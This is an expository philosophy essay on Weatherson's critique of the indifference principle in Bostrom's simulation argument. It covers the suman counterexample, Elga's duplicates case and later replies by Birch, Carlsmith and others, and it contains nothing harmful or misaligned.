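# Weatherson's "Are You a Sim?" and the indifference principle in the simulation argument

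## The step from "most people are simulated" to "I am probably simulated"

The simulation argument concerns the chance that we live in a computer simulation. Nick Bostrom wrote a first version in 2001 and published it in the *Philosophical Quarterly* as *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* (2003). The argument starts from a forecast about technology, unlike Descartes's deceiving demon. Our descendants may have enormously powerful computers and use them to run detailed simulations of their ancestors. If the simulated people are conscious, then most people who ever have experiences like ours may be simulated. Bostrom then argues that anyone who knew that most such people were simulated should conclude that they are very probably simulated themselves.

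Brian Weatherson, a philosopher then at Brown University, attacked that further step in *Are You a Sim?* (2003), published in the journal's next issue. Bostrom replied in the same journal with *The Simulation Argument* (2005). Weatherson uses "Sim", with a capital S, to mean a conscious person inside a simulation, as opposed to an unsimulated, flesh-and-blood human.

### The three possibilities

Bostrom assumes that consciousness does not require carbon-based brains. He needs only the claim that a computer would produce experiences if it copied the computations of a human brain in fine detail, for instance synapse by synapse. Weatherson grants this for the sake of argument.

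Bostrom estimates that simulating the entire mental history of humankind, which he calls an ancestor-simulation, would take very roughly 10^33 to 10^36 operations. Simulating people's surroundings adds less than one might expect, because the simulators need only fill in what somebody is observing. A computer with the mass of a large planet, built on designs that engineers can already describe, might perform 10^42 operations per second. Even if each ancestor-simulation took 10^36 operations, such a computer could run about a million of them every second.

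Bostrom then asks what fraction of all people with human-type experiences are Sims. Call this the simulated fraction, f_sim. It depends on three quantities:

- f_P is the fraction of civilisations at our level that survive to a "posthuman" stage, meaning technological maturity.
- f_I is the fraction of those mature civilisations that are interested in running ancestor-simulations and have the resources to do so.
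- N_I is the average number of ancestor-simulations that an interested civilisation runs.

Suppose that an average civilisation contains H people before it matures. For every H unsimulated lives there are then f_P × f_I × N_I × H simulated ones. H cancels, and what remains is

f_sim = (f_P × f_I × N_I) / (f_P × f_I × N_I + 1).

Let only one civilisation in a hundred mature, let only one in a hundred of those take an interest, and let each interested one run a million simulations. The product is 0.01 × 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 100, so f_sim is 100/101, or about 0.99. To bring the simulated fraction down to one half with the same N_I, f_P × f_I would have to fall to one in a million. Since N_I could be far larger than a million, Bostrom infers that at least one of three propositions is true:

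1. f_P is close to 0: almost no civilisation at our level reaches technological maturity.
2. f_I is close to 0: almost no mature civilisation wants to run ancestor-simulations.
3. f_sim is close to 1: almost all people with human-type experiences are Sims.

In *A Patch for the Simulation Argument* (2011), Bostrom and Kulczycki later showed that the formula can go wrong if civilisations that never run simulations have far larger populations before maturity than those that do. They offered two repairs that keep the three-way conclusion.

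In the body of Bostrom's paper, the third proposition is a claim about a fraction, as above, but the abstract states it as the claim that we are almost certainly living in a simulation. Getting from the first claim to the second takes a rule that links the fraction of people who are simulated to how likely each of us should think it is that we are simulated ourselves.

### The rule

The rule concerns credences, which are degrees of belief between 0 and 1. Someone who is 80% confident of something has a credence of 0.8 in it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* explains. A conditional credence, written Cr(A | B), is the credence in A supposing that B is true. It equals the credence that A and B are both true divided by the credence in B. For a fair die, the credence in rolling a six is 1/6. Supposing that the number is even, it is 1/6 divided by 1/2, or 1/3.

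The belief that one is a Sim is also a self-locating belief, which is about who, where or when one is rather than what the world is like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) illustrates the difference with a story by the philosopher David Lewis. Two gods know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts, and neither knows which of the two he is. Similarly, a person might know that f_sim is exactly 0.99, and even have a complete register of Sims and unsimulated humans, without knowing which entry is hers.

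For this situation Bostrom proposes what he calls a bland indifference principle. With SIM for the hypothesis "I am a Sim", it reads

Cr(SIM | f_sim = x) = x.

If 99% of people with human-type experiences are Sims, one's credence in being a Sim should be 0.99. Bostrom applies this rule only to a person who has no information that her own experiences are more or less likely than other human-type experiences to occur in a simulation.

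Bostrom applies the rule both to identical minds and to minds that are merely similar. Identical minds, in his sense, have exactly the same information and experiences, so a person could not tell from her own experience which of them she is. Similar minds are all typically human, but each has experiences of its own. Bostrom maintains that the rule holds for similar minds too, as long as one has no information about which of them are simulated, and he refers to his book *Anthropic Bias* (2002) for a stronger principle that covers both cases. The simulation argument needs this extension because the simulated fraction is calculated over everyone with human-type experiences, including medieval shepherds, whose experiences a reader of philosophy journals can tell from her own.

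Under the old principle of indifference, a person should spread her credence evenly over possibilities when her evidence favours none of them. This gives conflicting answers depending on how she divides the possibilities. Suppose she knows only that a square's side is between 1 and 4 centimetres long. If she divides the range of lengths into three equal intervals, her credence that the side is between 1 and 2 centimetres is 1/3. If she instead divides the range of areas into fifteen equal intervals, her credence in the same proposition, that the area is between 1 and 4 square centimetres, is 3/15, or 1/5. Bostrom says his rule avoids this problem because it requires indifference only about which observer one is.

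This argument has some merit. Unlike lengths and areas, people are already divided into individuals, and once we decide whom to count, the number x is a fact about the world. But we have to make that decision, and also decide which properties of people the rule may be used for, and critics have raised objections on both points.

Bostrom also distinguishes his bland principle from the Doomsday argument, on which our early place in the order of human births raises the probability that humanity will end soon. In that argument, we reason as if we were a random sample of all the people who will ever live, even though we know that we live in the early twenty-first century. Bostrom insists that his principle applies only to people who do not know which group they belong to.

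### What hangs on it

Bostrom claims that one of the three propositions is true, not that we are Sims. He suggests spreading one's credence roughly evenly among the three, which puts SIM at about one third. Harris, in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, attributes a later figure of roughly 20% to him.

Weatherson considers that humanity might die out, run into unexpected limits on computing power or lose interest in simulations, but he finds none of these likely and expects Sims to far outnumber humans. Bostrom's web page *The Simulation Argument* notes that Weatherson, though a critic of the argument, accepts that most human-like people are simulated, while Bostrom thinks we lack the grounds to rule out either alternative to this claim. However, Weatherson thinks a person can know that most people like her are Sims and still be very confident that she is human, without breaking any norm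 of reasoning.

Birch (2012), in *On the 'Simulation Argument' and Selective Scepticism*, gives a calculation that shows how much turns on this. Take someone with a credence of 0.7 that either almost no civilisation matures or almost no mature civilisation wants simulations. Because at least one of the three propositions is true, she must give a credence of at least 0.3 to the remaining one, that f_sim is close to 1. Her credence in SIM is then at least

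Cr(SIM | f_sim ≈ 1) × 0.3.

The bland principle sets the first factor at nearly 1, so she must give SIM a probability of about 0.3 or more, whatever she thought about simulations before she met the argument. Without the principle, the first factor could be anything. If it were 0.01, she would only have to give SIM a probability of at least 0.003. The forecasts about technology would still be interesting, but accepting them would no longer require anyone to take seriously the idea of being a Sim. Weatherson is already confident that most people like us are Sims, so if he accepted the principle, he would have to be just as confident that he is one himself.

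### Junk DNA and bets

On the same web page Bostrom complains that Weatherson never dealt with the arguments given for the principle in the original paper. Two of them carry most of the weight. (A third appeals to simulated fractions that climb towards 100%.)

Bostrom compares being a Sim to carrying a certain genetic sequence. Suppose that x% of people carry a sequence S in their "junk" DNA, that only a gene assay can reveal S, and that S has no known correlation with any observable trait. A person who has not had her DNA sequenced should surely have a credence of x% that she carries S. Carriers and non-carriers have different minds and experiences, as any two people do, but this does not change what her credence should be.

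The analogy shows that the rule can apply even when the people counted are not exact duplicates of oneself, since everyone uses population frequencies in this way. A critic therefore has to name a difference between people that bears on whether they are Sims.

But the analogy doesn't show that there is no such difference. Suppose 60% of people carry S, and geneticists discover that 10% of carriers are left-handed, compared with 40% of non-carriers. A group of 1,000 people would then include 60 left-handed carriers and 160 left-handed non-carriers. A left-handed person should have a credence of 60/220, or about 0.27, that she carries S, even though 60% of the population carries it. Birch makes the same point in general terms, saying that once a person's evidence discriminates between the hypotheses, ordinary updating on that evidence replaces the rule. He then argues that our evidence does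 discriminate between them.

The DNA and simulation cases also differ in why we are ignorant. Geneticists can sequence thousands of people and look for traits that correlate with S, so "no known correlation" can be the result of a search. No one has compared a group of Sims with a group of unsimulated humans. Bostrom requires only that we have no information from which to predict a difference between their experiences. We may well meet that condition, but if so, it is because we have no data at all. This is a weaker basis than the DNA case suggests, and Weatherson exploits the weakness in his different readings of the principle.

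In the argument from betting, everyone in a world of 1,000 people, 990 of them Sims, bets on whether he or she is a Sim. If they all follow the principle and bet that they are Sims, 990 win, whereas only ten win if they all bet the other way. The same setup also gives the exact credence. On the usual link between belief and betting, a credence of 0.99 in SIM makes $99 an acceptable price for a ticket that pays $100 if one is a Sim. If all 1,000 people buy at that price, the 990 Sims gain $1 each and the ten humans lose $99 each, so the group breaks even. The group makes money at any lower price and loses money at any higher one.

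Weatherson tests this step with a comparison in his blog post. He imagines that 99.999% of conscious beings feel cold. If everybody bet on feeling cold, 99,999 out of every 100,000 would win, but a person who feels warm would be foolish to make that bet. A policy that works for almost everyone can still be wrong for someone who has information about her own case. Weatherson believes we have such information about being material, since we can see that we are. Thomas Dent, a commenter on the post, objected that nobody can be mistaken about feeling cold, whereas our sense of being material might well be mistaken.

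Dent is right that the two cases differ, and comparing them does not by itself show that we can tell we are unsimulated. But it does show what the betting argument depends on. Bostrom compares only two policies, everybody betting one way and everybody betting the other. That is fair if no one has any reason to bet differently from the rest, which is the condition he attached to the indifference principle. Someone who thinks that unsimulated humans have evidence that Sims lack will reject this comparison, so counting the winners under each policy will not persuade her.

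## Testing the principle as a rule of probability

Bostrom's DNA analogy puts another property, carrying a genetic sequence, in the place of being a Sim. Weatherson infers that a more general rule lies behind the bland principle, and he spends most of *Are You a Sim?* testing it. Let f_Φ be the fraction of people with human-type experiences who have the property Φ. According to the general indifference rule, for every property Φ,

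Cr(Φ | f_Φ = x) = x.

Here Cr(Φ) is a person's credence that she herself has Φ. If Φ is being a Sim, the rule is Bostrom's principle. Bostrom never states the general rule, so Weatherson has to work out what it might mean. Cr could stand for the credences a person has now, given everything she knows, or for the prior credences she should have before taking her particular evidence into account. The rule could also cover all properties or only some. Weatherson tests four versions on Rat, an imaginary person who is much like us but perfectly rational.

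### Spaghetti westerns and the urn

If the rule governs Rat's current credences and covers every property, it is false. Rat may know that few people like spaghetti westerns and that she likes them herself, but the rule would require her to doubt that she does. Weatherson adds that Bostrom agrees that this version of the rule is false.

In his 2005 reply, *The Simulation Argument*, Bostrom answers with the example of an urn in which 90% of the balls are black. Someone who has drawn a ball without looking at it should have a credence of 0.9 that it is black. If she then looks and sees that it is white, she should drop that credence to 0, although the urn holds the same mixture as before. This change follows from the requirement of total evidence, the norm that a credence should rest on everything one knows, and is no objection to using the proportion when one has nothing else to go on.

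Bostrom (2003) had already applied this norm to another fraction, the proportion of civilisations that reach maturity. If almost none do, we should expect ours to fail too. But if we discovered a giant asteroid about to hit us, we could be more confident of our extinction than the general failure rate warrants.

### Suman

Weatherson next limits the rule to properties that Rat does not know whether she has. This excludes a taste for westerns but includes being a Sim. He then invents a property to show that the rule is still false.

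Last night Rat stubbed her toe while she was listening to bootleg recordings of the Go-Betweens, watching baseball, drinking vodka, rocking in her chair and thinking about the simulation argument. Let C be the property of ever having had an experience almost exactly like that. Rat knows that she has C, and she is very confident that nobody else does. Weatherson then sorts people by whether they are Sims and whether they have C:

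| | Has C | Lacks C |
|---|---|---|
| Unsimulated human | suman | him |
| Sim | him | suman |

A "suman" is an unsimulated human who has C or a Sim who lacks it. A "him" is a Sim who has C or an unsimulated human who lacks it.

Since almost nobody has C, the sumans are almost exactly the Sims. If f_sim is above 0.9, then f_suman is above 0.85. Rat cannot tell whether she is a Sim or an unsimulated human, which leaves her equally unsure whether she is a suman. The restricted rule therefore applies to both properties. It gives her

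Cr(Sim) > 0.9 and Cr(suman) > 0.85.

She must therefore have a credence below 0.1 that she is not a Sim and below 0.15 that she is not a suman. Her credence that at least one of these holds is below 0.25. If neither holds, she is both a Sim and a suman, which makes her a Sim who lacks C. So her credence that she lacks C is above 0.75, even though she knows that she has it.

Bostrom answers that Rat has information about whether she is a suman. His principle applies only to someone with no information that bears on the question, which is a stricter condition than not knowing the answer. Rat knows that she has C, and the left-hand column of the table shows that a person who has C is a suman if and only if she is an unsimulated human. So if her credence in being a Sim is 0.9, her credence in being a suman should be 0.1, however many sumans there are, which makes her credences consistent.

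This removes the contradiction, but Bostrom now has to explain why C is relevant to whether Rat is a suman but not to whether she is a Sim.

### The parallel with grue

Weatherson tries to draw the distinction in purely logical terms. Suppose the rule skips any property Φ for which there is a more specific property Φ′ such that Rat knows that if she has Φ, she has Φ′. Rat knows that she has C, which the Sims among the sumans lack, so she knows that if she is a suman, she is a human suman. The rule therefore skips being a suman, as Bostrom would want. But she also knows that if she is a Sim, she is a Sim with C, and hence a him. The rule therefore skips being a Sim as well, so Bostrom can no longer derive his principle from it.

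This particular restriction doesn't work for anyone. Rat knows that if she has blood group O, she is a person with blood group O who has C, so the restriction would stop her from using even the frequency of blood groups. Its failure therefore doesn't count against Bostrom in particular. But Weatherson has a better argument that every restriction of this formal kind will fail.

He takes it from the philosopher Nelson Goodman's *Fact, Fiction and Forecast* (1955). Suppose that "grue" applies to things first observed before a certain future date if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. We expect emeralds first observed after the date to be green, although the same record fits the prediction that they will be grue, and therefore blue. We can't reject "grue" just because its definition mentions a date, since the words we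 start with determine which definitions need one. Let "bleen" be the same word as "grue" with the colours exchanged. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if first observed before the date, and otherwise bleen".

The same reversal works for Rat. We define "suman" and "him" using "human", "Sim" and C, but someone who started with "suman" and "him" could use them and C to define the other two. An unsimulated human would be a suman who has C or a him who lacks it, and a Sim would be a him who has C or a suman who lacks it. Both sets of definitions are correct, and nothing in their logical form makes one pair of properties basic and the other artificial.

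Bostrom never offered a formal restriction, and on his web page, *The Simulation Argument*, he complains that Weatherson misinterpreted the principle. His condition concerns what a person's information bears on, and we need some knowledge of the world to judge that. Insurers also need such knowledge to decide which frequencies to use. The grue argument is no more of a problem for Bostrom than for insurers, provided we can judge what is relevant to being a Sim about as well as they can judge what is relevant to a house fire.

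### Prior credences and the independence premise

A commenter on Weatherson's 2004 blog post, lindley, objected that the counterexamples misunderstand conditional probability. Lindley argued that Cr(SIM | f_sim = x) is conditional only on a value for the fraction, so Rat's memories of last night should not affect it. Weatherson's last version of the rule is close to this, since it applies only to prior credences, and he grants that it does not look unreasonable. Before Rat takes her own evidence into account, she should have a tiny credence in C, so the conflict over suman does not arise.

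However, the simulation argument is about what we should believe now. To get from prior credences to current ones, Weatherson supplies two premises:

- **P1.** A priori, Rat's credence in being a Sim, given that f_sim = x, is x.
- **P2.** All of Rat's evidence is probabilistically independent of whether she is a Sim.

It follows that Rat's current credence in being a Sim, given that f_sim = x, is still x. Evidence is independent of a hypothesis if learning it leaves one's credence in the hypothesis unchanged. In Rat's case, independence means that a Sim would be exactly as likely as an unsimulated human to have her evidence.

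Bostrom's wording is slightly different, as the philosopher Jamie Dreier pointed out to Weatherson. Read literally, it requires the probability that an unsimulated human has an experience, minus the probability that a Sim has it, to be the same for Rat's experience as for every other human-type experience. On a complete, finite list of possible experiences, the probabilities add up to 1 for humans and to 1 for Sims, so the differences add up to 0. If the differences are all equal, each must be 0. Rat's experience is then equally likely for an unsimulated human and for a Sim, which is what the argument needs.

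In his reply, Bostrom corrects P2 by replacing it with P*, the independence premise. According to P*, once the simulated fraction f_sim is given, the rest of our evidence hardly bears on SIM. This condition matters because some evidence bears on SIM by changing our estimate of f_sim. If engineers found that conscious simulations took little computing power to run, we should raise our estimate of f_sim and with it our credence in SIM. Such evidence doesn't conflict with P*, which already supposes a value for f_sim.

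The word "hardly" implies that the independence is only approximate, and how much this matters depends on f_sim. If f_sim is 0.999, the odds that Rat is a Sim start at 999 to 1. If her evidence is ten times as likely for an unsimulated human as for a Sim, the odds fall to 99.9 to 1, and her credence in SIM is still about 0.99. If f_sim is only 0.9, the same evidence takes the odds from 9 to 1 down to 0.9 to 1, and her credence falls to about 0.47. The argument can therefore withstand much more relevant evidence if Sims are overwhelmingly common than if they merely outnumber humans.

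Thomas (2024), in *Simulation Expectation*, illustrates the inference with smoking. One smoker in fifteen develops lung cancer, so a smoker with no other information should have a credence of 1/15 that she will develop it. She does have other information, but little of it is relevant, so her credence should stay at about 1/15. Thomas applies the same reasoning to Sims and likewise shows that approximate irrelevance is enough when the ratio of Sims to humans is very high. But he finds Bostrom's claim that our other evidence is largely irrelevant only "somewhat plausible" and difficult to assess.

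### Evidence that would count

Bostrom's examples of evidence that would bear on SIM include black trench coats, a notice in one's visual field and an unusually interesting life. The strength of each as evidence depends on how much more common it is among Sims than among unsimulated humans. A notice announcing that one is in a simulation would be powerful evidence, since simulators could easily produce it and little else could. A trench coat would be evidence only for someone with reason to think that simulators favour such coats.

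The argument from interesting lives is harder to dismiss. If simulators prefer to simulate remarkable people, then someone with a dull life has some evidence that she is not a Sim. Bostrom replies that such considerations are "at best weak and speculative", and Thomas quotes him with approval. Thomas adds that simulators may run a whole world for the sake of a few interesting people, in which case everyone else in it would be a Sim with a dull life.

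The objection works better against simulations of a single mind. In his original paper, Bostrom estimates that there would have to be about 100 billion times as many of these as ancestor-simulations before most Sims lived in them, because each ancestor-simulation contains all of humankind.

The independence premise is also more demanding than these examples suggest, because small differences multiply. Suppose Rat knows a thousand separate facts about herself, each just 1% likelier for an unsimulated human than for a Sim, and the facts are independent of one another within each group. Together they are 1.01^1000, or about 21,000, times likelier for a human, which is enough to lower her credence in SIM from 0.999 to below 0.05. Nobody has shown that our evidence consistently favors one side like this, but Bostrom needs all of our evidence taken together to be nearly irrelevant, not just each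 piece of it.

Weatherson's other point is that two facts can be irrelevant separately and relevant together. Suppose that half of all Sims and half of all unsimulated humans are left-handed, and that half of each group have green eyes. Among the humans the two traits are unrelated, so a quarter have both. Suppose also that simulators save effort by building Sims from a few templates in which the traits always go together, so half of all Sims have both. Neither trait alone should change Rat's odds of being a Sim, but if she has both, she should double them. Someone could therefore correctly judge each item of Rat's evidence irrelevant and still be wrong to conclude that the evidence as a whole is irrelevant.

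Some philosophers reject the independence premise. In *Are we living in a computer simulation?*, Schwarz argues that his evidence is more likely in scenarios without a simulation than in those with one. He also considers simulation scenarios less probable before taking any evidence into account, and he needs both claims to conclude that he is very unlikely to be in a simulation.

### A thousand people, one of whom has C

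A small example shows what the independence premise adds to the principle. It is a reconstruction and does not appear in Weatherson's paper or Bostrom's. Rat knows that there are 1,000 people, that 900 of them are Sims and that exactly one person has C. She does not yet know that she is that person. In some possible worlds the person with C is a Sim, and in the others that person is an unsimulated human. Let q be Rat's credence that the person with C is a Sim.

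Rat follows the usual form of indifference about self-location. Builes, who finds existing formulations ambiguous and defends a more precise one in *Center Indifference and Skepticism*, describes the rule roughly as saying that, within any given possible world, one should be indifferent between the hypotheses about who one is that are compatible with one's evidence. So within each world, Rat assigns a credence of 1/1,000 to being each of the 1,000 people. Her credence in SIM is therefore 0.9 whatever q is, as Bostrom's principle requires.

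Now she learns that she has C. Before she learned it, her credences were

- Cr(SIM and C) = q × 1/1,000
- Cr(not SIM and C) = (1 − q) × 1/1,000.

These add up to 1/1,000, so

Cr(SIM | C) = (q/1,000) / (1/1,000) = q.

Her new credence that she is a Sim equals her old credence that the person with C is a Sim. If q was 0.9, she stays at 0.9. If q was 0.01, she is now almost certain that she is human, although she followed the indifference rule at every step. Once she knows that she has C, each world contains only one person she could be, so the rule no longer divides her credence between people in the same world.

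The rule cannot settle q because q is a credence about what the world is like, and the rule covers only who one is within a world. Rat could reach 0.9 by treating each of the 1,000 people as equally likely to be the one with C. But she could also give equal credence to "the person with C is a Sim" and "the person with C is human", which makes q one half. This is the old problem with the principle of indifference, and limiting the rule to hypotheses about which observer one is does not remove it here, so Bostrom needs more than the rule to justify 0.9.

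Bostrom replies that we have no grounds to think that simulators favour C. If they don't, the same proportion of Sims and humans should have C, and q is 0.9. Weatherson objects that the independence premise requires a reason to think C irrelevant, and having no reason to think it relevant doesn't supply one. He also argues that inferring irrelevance from a lack of reasons leads to a contradiction. We have no reason to think that C favours sumans over hims either, so by the same reasoning C should be irrelevant to whether Rat is a suman. About 90% of the 1,000 people are sumans, so she should remain about 90% confident that she is one after learning that she has C. But a suman with C is an unsimulated human, so her credence in SIM should be about 0.1, whereas the same reasoning applied to Sims and humans put it at 0.9.

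Bostrom could answer that being a Sim is a natural category and being a suman is not. Weatherson thinks this reverses Goodman's lesson, which is that evidence should change our credences about natural properties most. Examining emeralds, for example, makes us confident that they are green but gives us little reason to think they are grue. But on the independence premise, Rat's evidence doesn't change the credence in "I am human" and greatly changes the credence in "I am a suman".

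This part of Weatherson's case is weak, because the pattern he finds suspicious is ordinary. Suppose that 90% of people are rhesus-positive, that 10% are left-handed, and that the two traits are unrelated. Then 82% of people have the artificial property of being either right-handed and rhesus-positive or left-handed and rhesus-negative. When someone learns that she is left-handed, her credence in being rhesus-positive stays at 0.9, but her credence in having the artificial property falls from 0.82 to 0.1. Any two unrelated properties will produce such a compound. The example shows that suman gives no reason to think C and being a Sim are related, though it does not show that they are unrelated.

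Weatherson's distinction between the two kinds of ignorance is harder to answer. We would readily bet that a person with an odd toe-stubbing story is rhesus-positive because we know something about blood and toes, but we know nothing about how simulators choose what to simulate. Weatherson later complained more generally, in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?* (2005), that adopting an indifference principle usually means confusing risk with uncertainty.

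Weatherson's own position also has a problem. For Rat to end with a credence of 0.01 in SIM, she must think C is about 890 times more likely for an unsimulated human than for a Sim. Ignorance about simulators supports this strong opinion about stubbed toes no better than it supports the view that they are irrelevant to SIM. To be confident that she is human, Rat needs another kind of evidence, which Weatherson believes perception supplies.

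In a shorter argument in his blog post, Weatherson applies indifference only to beings whose experiences he could not tell from his own. He thinks there are probably no others, so the group contains only himself. He assumes that he is material, so everyone in the group is material, and his probability of being material is 1. In the thousand-person case, this amounts to assuming that q is 0. Weatherson defends the assumption by saying that Bostrom's argument is supposed to start from our ordinary beliefs about the world. He also sees no reason to include beings that he knows he is not.

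## Whom to count, and how the ratio could be known

Indifference is most plausible between people whose experiences are exactly alike, because none of them can tell from her experience which one she is. Elga defends it for this case in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004). His villain, Dr. Evil, is about to destroy the Earth from a base on the moon when the Philosophy Defense Force informs him by message that they have built a duplicate of him in a replica of the base. The duplicate has the same experiences, including reading the message, and will be tortured unless he surrenders. Elga thinks Dr. Evil should have equal credence in being Dr. Evil and in being the duplicate, and should therefore surrender.

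### Exact duplicates

Under Elga's principle, two possibilities about who one is and what time it is deserve equal credence if they belong to the same possible world and the people in them are in subjectively indistinguishable states, with the same apparent memories and experiences that feel the same. Elga calls it absurd to drop the same-world requirement, because a person would then have to give as much credence to being a brain in a vat in some other possible world as to her ordinary view of herself. She therefore has reason to doubt that view if she believes that a deceived duplicate of her actually exists, but not if she merely imagines one. Someone who knows that she has 99 exact duplicates in simulations and none outside them should have a credence of 0.99 in SIM, as Bostrom's rule also requires.

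Elga argues for the principle with a story about a man called Al. Al goes to sleep knowing that researchers will toss a coin with a 10% chance of heads and will then duplicate him, whichever way it lands. In the morning Al and the duplicate wake in indistinguishable states. Elga makes three claims about what Al should believe on waking:

1. Cr(heads) = 0.1. Al knew the chance beforehand and has learned nothing about the toss since.
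2. Cr(heads | I am Al) = 0.1. The duplication goes the same way on either result, so finding out that he is Al would tell him nothing about the coin.
3. Cr(heads | either heads and I am Al, or tails and I am the duplicate) = 0.1.

The second claim implies that "tails and I am Al" is nine times as probable as "heads and I am Al". The third implies that "tails and I am the duplicate" is nine times as probable as "heads and I am Al". The two tails possibilities are therefore equally probable, and since their credences add up to 0.9, each gets 0.45. "Heads and I am Al" gets a ninth of that, 0.05, which leaves 0.05 for "heads and I am the duplicate".

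| | I am Al | I am the duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Tails | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Each column adds up to one half. The coin has no bearing on who Al is, so his credence should also be one half if nobody tosses a coin.

Only the third claim is controversial. Elga supports it with a variant in which the researchers let just one of the two wake up, Al after heads and the duplicate after tails, and keep the other in a coma. Whoever wakes knows that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate. Elga thinks this gives him no evidence about the toss, so his credence in heads should stay at 0.1. Remembering being Al is no reason to raise it, because Al knew in advance that somebody would wake with exactly these memories, whatever the result. If whoever woke trusted those memories, he would always conclude that the coin had landed heads, although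 it lands tails nine times out of ten.

Weatherson replied in 2005 that Elga treats an uncertain proposition as a risky one. A proposition is risky if we have good reason to give it a particular probability, as we do for a number on a fair roulette wheel. It is uncertain if we have no such reason, and Weatherson's example is a nuclear attack on an American city this century. He represents uncertainty by a range of credences, so Al could have a range from 0.2 to 0.8 both for being Al and for being the duplicate. This treats the two possibilities alike without giving either a credence of one half.

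Weatherson illustrates the mistake with a horse race. Mack rolls a fair die to decide which of six horses to back. Jane knows this but knows nothing about the horses. Her credence that the die landed on two is 1/6, while her credence that horse two will win has no definite value. When she hears Mack celebrating next door, she learns that the die landed on two if and only if horse two won, so her credence about the die becomes as indefinite as her credence about the horse. Likewise, the man who wakes in the coma case knows that the coin landed heads if and only if he is Al. If he is uncertain who he is, he should become uncertain about the coin too.

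The arithmetic supports Weatherson on one point. If Al's credence in being Al can be anything from 0.2 to 0.8 however the coin lands, then his credence in heads, given what he knows in the coma case, can be anything from about 0.03 to 0.31. It is exactly 0.1 only if his credence in being Al is one half. Elga's third claim therefore already contains the conclusion, and the argument depends on whether the coma case supports that claim independently.

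The comparison with the race is imperfect. Horses differ in speed, so Jane is ignorant of facts that would favour one of them, whereas no evidence available to Al or his duplicate distinguishes them. Weatherson's ranges also don't help anyone who wants to be confident that she is human. If 99 of 100 exact duplicates are Sims, treating all 100 alike may leave her with a wide range of probabilities for SIM, but it cannot leave her with only low ones.

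Weatherson also points out that with infinitely many duplicates, the principle gives a credence of 0 to being any particular one of them, although the credence in being one of them is 1. This breaks the standard rule that the probabilities of separate possibilities add up even when there are infinitely many of them. He does not consider the objection decisive, and Thomas notes that all reasoning from frequencies faces serious problems in infinite populations.

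In *Against Self-Location*, Adlam (2024) goes further than Weatherson and argues that no particular consistent set of credences about which exact duplicate one is can be rationally compelling. No physical process assigns a person to one duplicate rather than another, the way a throw determines how a die lands. A person's choice of bets shows only how much they care about each duplicate's winnings.

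### People who are merely similar

Elga's principle covers few, if any, of the Sims in Bostrom's argument, because even a detailed ancestor-simulation would not exactly reproduce the experiences of someone who had really lived, as Bostrom concedes. This supports Brian Weatherson's 2004 argument that his comparison class, the beings among whom he should count Sims and humans, probably contains only himself. He adds that the many ways to enlarge the class give inconsistent results.

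Carlsmith (2022), in *A Stranger Priority?*, raises the same worry with a story about a bookshelf. A government whose scientists have always seemed reliable announces that humans are alone in a finite universe and that it will one day run a billion ancestor-simulations. Many details of history will be lost by then, and none of the Sims will have the same books on their shelves as you. You see the books on your shelf and conclude that you are not a Sim.

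Suppose instead that all the Sims will be squid-people with tentacles. Then it seems you could tell that you are human by looking at your arms. This inference has the same form as the one about books, since in both you observe something about yourself that is supposed to be true of no Sim. If the inference from your arms works, it is hard to see why the one about books does not.

Carlsmith thinks both inferences fail against the best version of the simulation argument. He imagines a scientist in a white room who is about to press a button that she believes will create a billion Sims with exactly her present experiences. She can hardly be confident that she is the unsimulated one. In a variant, her scanner cannot copy the random speckles of light in her visual field, so every Sim sees different speckles. If only exact duplicates count, she is alone in her comparison class and has no reason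 to suspect that she is a Sim. But then, if she reads a note saying that a student has repaired the scanner, she should become almost certain that she is one. Carlsmith doubts that the speckles could matter so much.

The books and the speckles pick out one person, but they don't show whether that person is a Sim. The bookshelf story has one unsimulated planet and a billion simulated ones. People on all of them hear the same announcement, which is true only on the unsimulated planet. Before you consider your own experiences, you have no reason to expect your particular books on the unsimulated planet rather than on any given simulated one, so seeing them leaves the odds that you are a Sim at a billion to one. You cannot add "no Sim has these books" as evidence, because you learned it from an announcement that the Sims also hear.

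The thousand-person example gave no way to set the credence that the person with a unique experience is a Sim. This reasoning sets it by spreading credence evenly over possible worlds that differ in which planet your books are on. Elga's principle does not require that even spread, so Carlsmith is relying on a judgement about prior credences, which amounts to a concrete form of the independence premise. He also assumes that a person's evidence consists of her experiences, which Weatherson denies.

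Still, the judgement about books is hard to resist. Someone who thought her books were a thousand times more likely to turn up on the unsimulated planet than on any given simulated one would still face odds of a million to one. The judgement about squid is shakier. The alternative there is a world in which some other species simulates humans who wrongly expect to simulate squid-people. Applying the argument requires comparing how likely different species are to become simulators or Sims, and nobody has data on that. Carlsmith accepts the conclusion in the squid case too, but admits that it is hard to say how far such arguments extend.

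### Trusting the evidence about computers

Even with the comparison class settled, someone has to estimate how many of its members are Sims. Bostrom does this from what physicists and engineers know about computers. Birch objects that this requires a selective scepticism, because three claims cannot all be true:

- We have good evidence about the physical limits of computing. Bostrom needs this to estimate the ratio.
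- We have no evidence that bears on whether we are simulated, such as evidence that we have two real human hands. Bostrom needs this to apply his indifference principle.
- Our evidence about our own bodies is at least as good as our evidence about the limits of computing.

If Bostrom gives up the second claim, he loses his indifference principle. He could instead give up the first and argue that either we are simulated, or our evidence about computers is sound and one of his three propositions follows. Birch replies by changing the DNA example. Suppose someone tells you that 60% of people carry the sequence S, but you know that only non-carriers reliably hear the true figure. If you are a carrier, the real figure might be 5% or 95%, so you have no reason to set your credence in being a carrier at 0.6 or higher. A Sim is in the carrier's position, since what she learns about computers may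 be false of the world outside the simulation.

Birch argues that a Sim could not establish even a minimum for the power of real computers. The Sim might reason that a real computer must be as powerful as any computer it simulates. But simulators can make someone believe in a powerful computer without simulating one, because they only have to give a single observer the right experiences.

Birch allows an exception for exact duplicates. An unsimulated woman and her simulated duplicate share a world and have the same beliefs about its physics, so if hers are justified, either of them can doubt which one she is without doubting the physics. But if the duplicate is inexact and sees bananas in a different colour, neither can be sure what colour bananas are. To extend the exception to people who are merely similar, Bostrom needs a reason to think that Sims generally see accurate evidence about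 the limits of computing, and Birch finds none.

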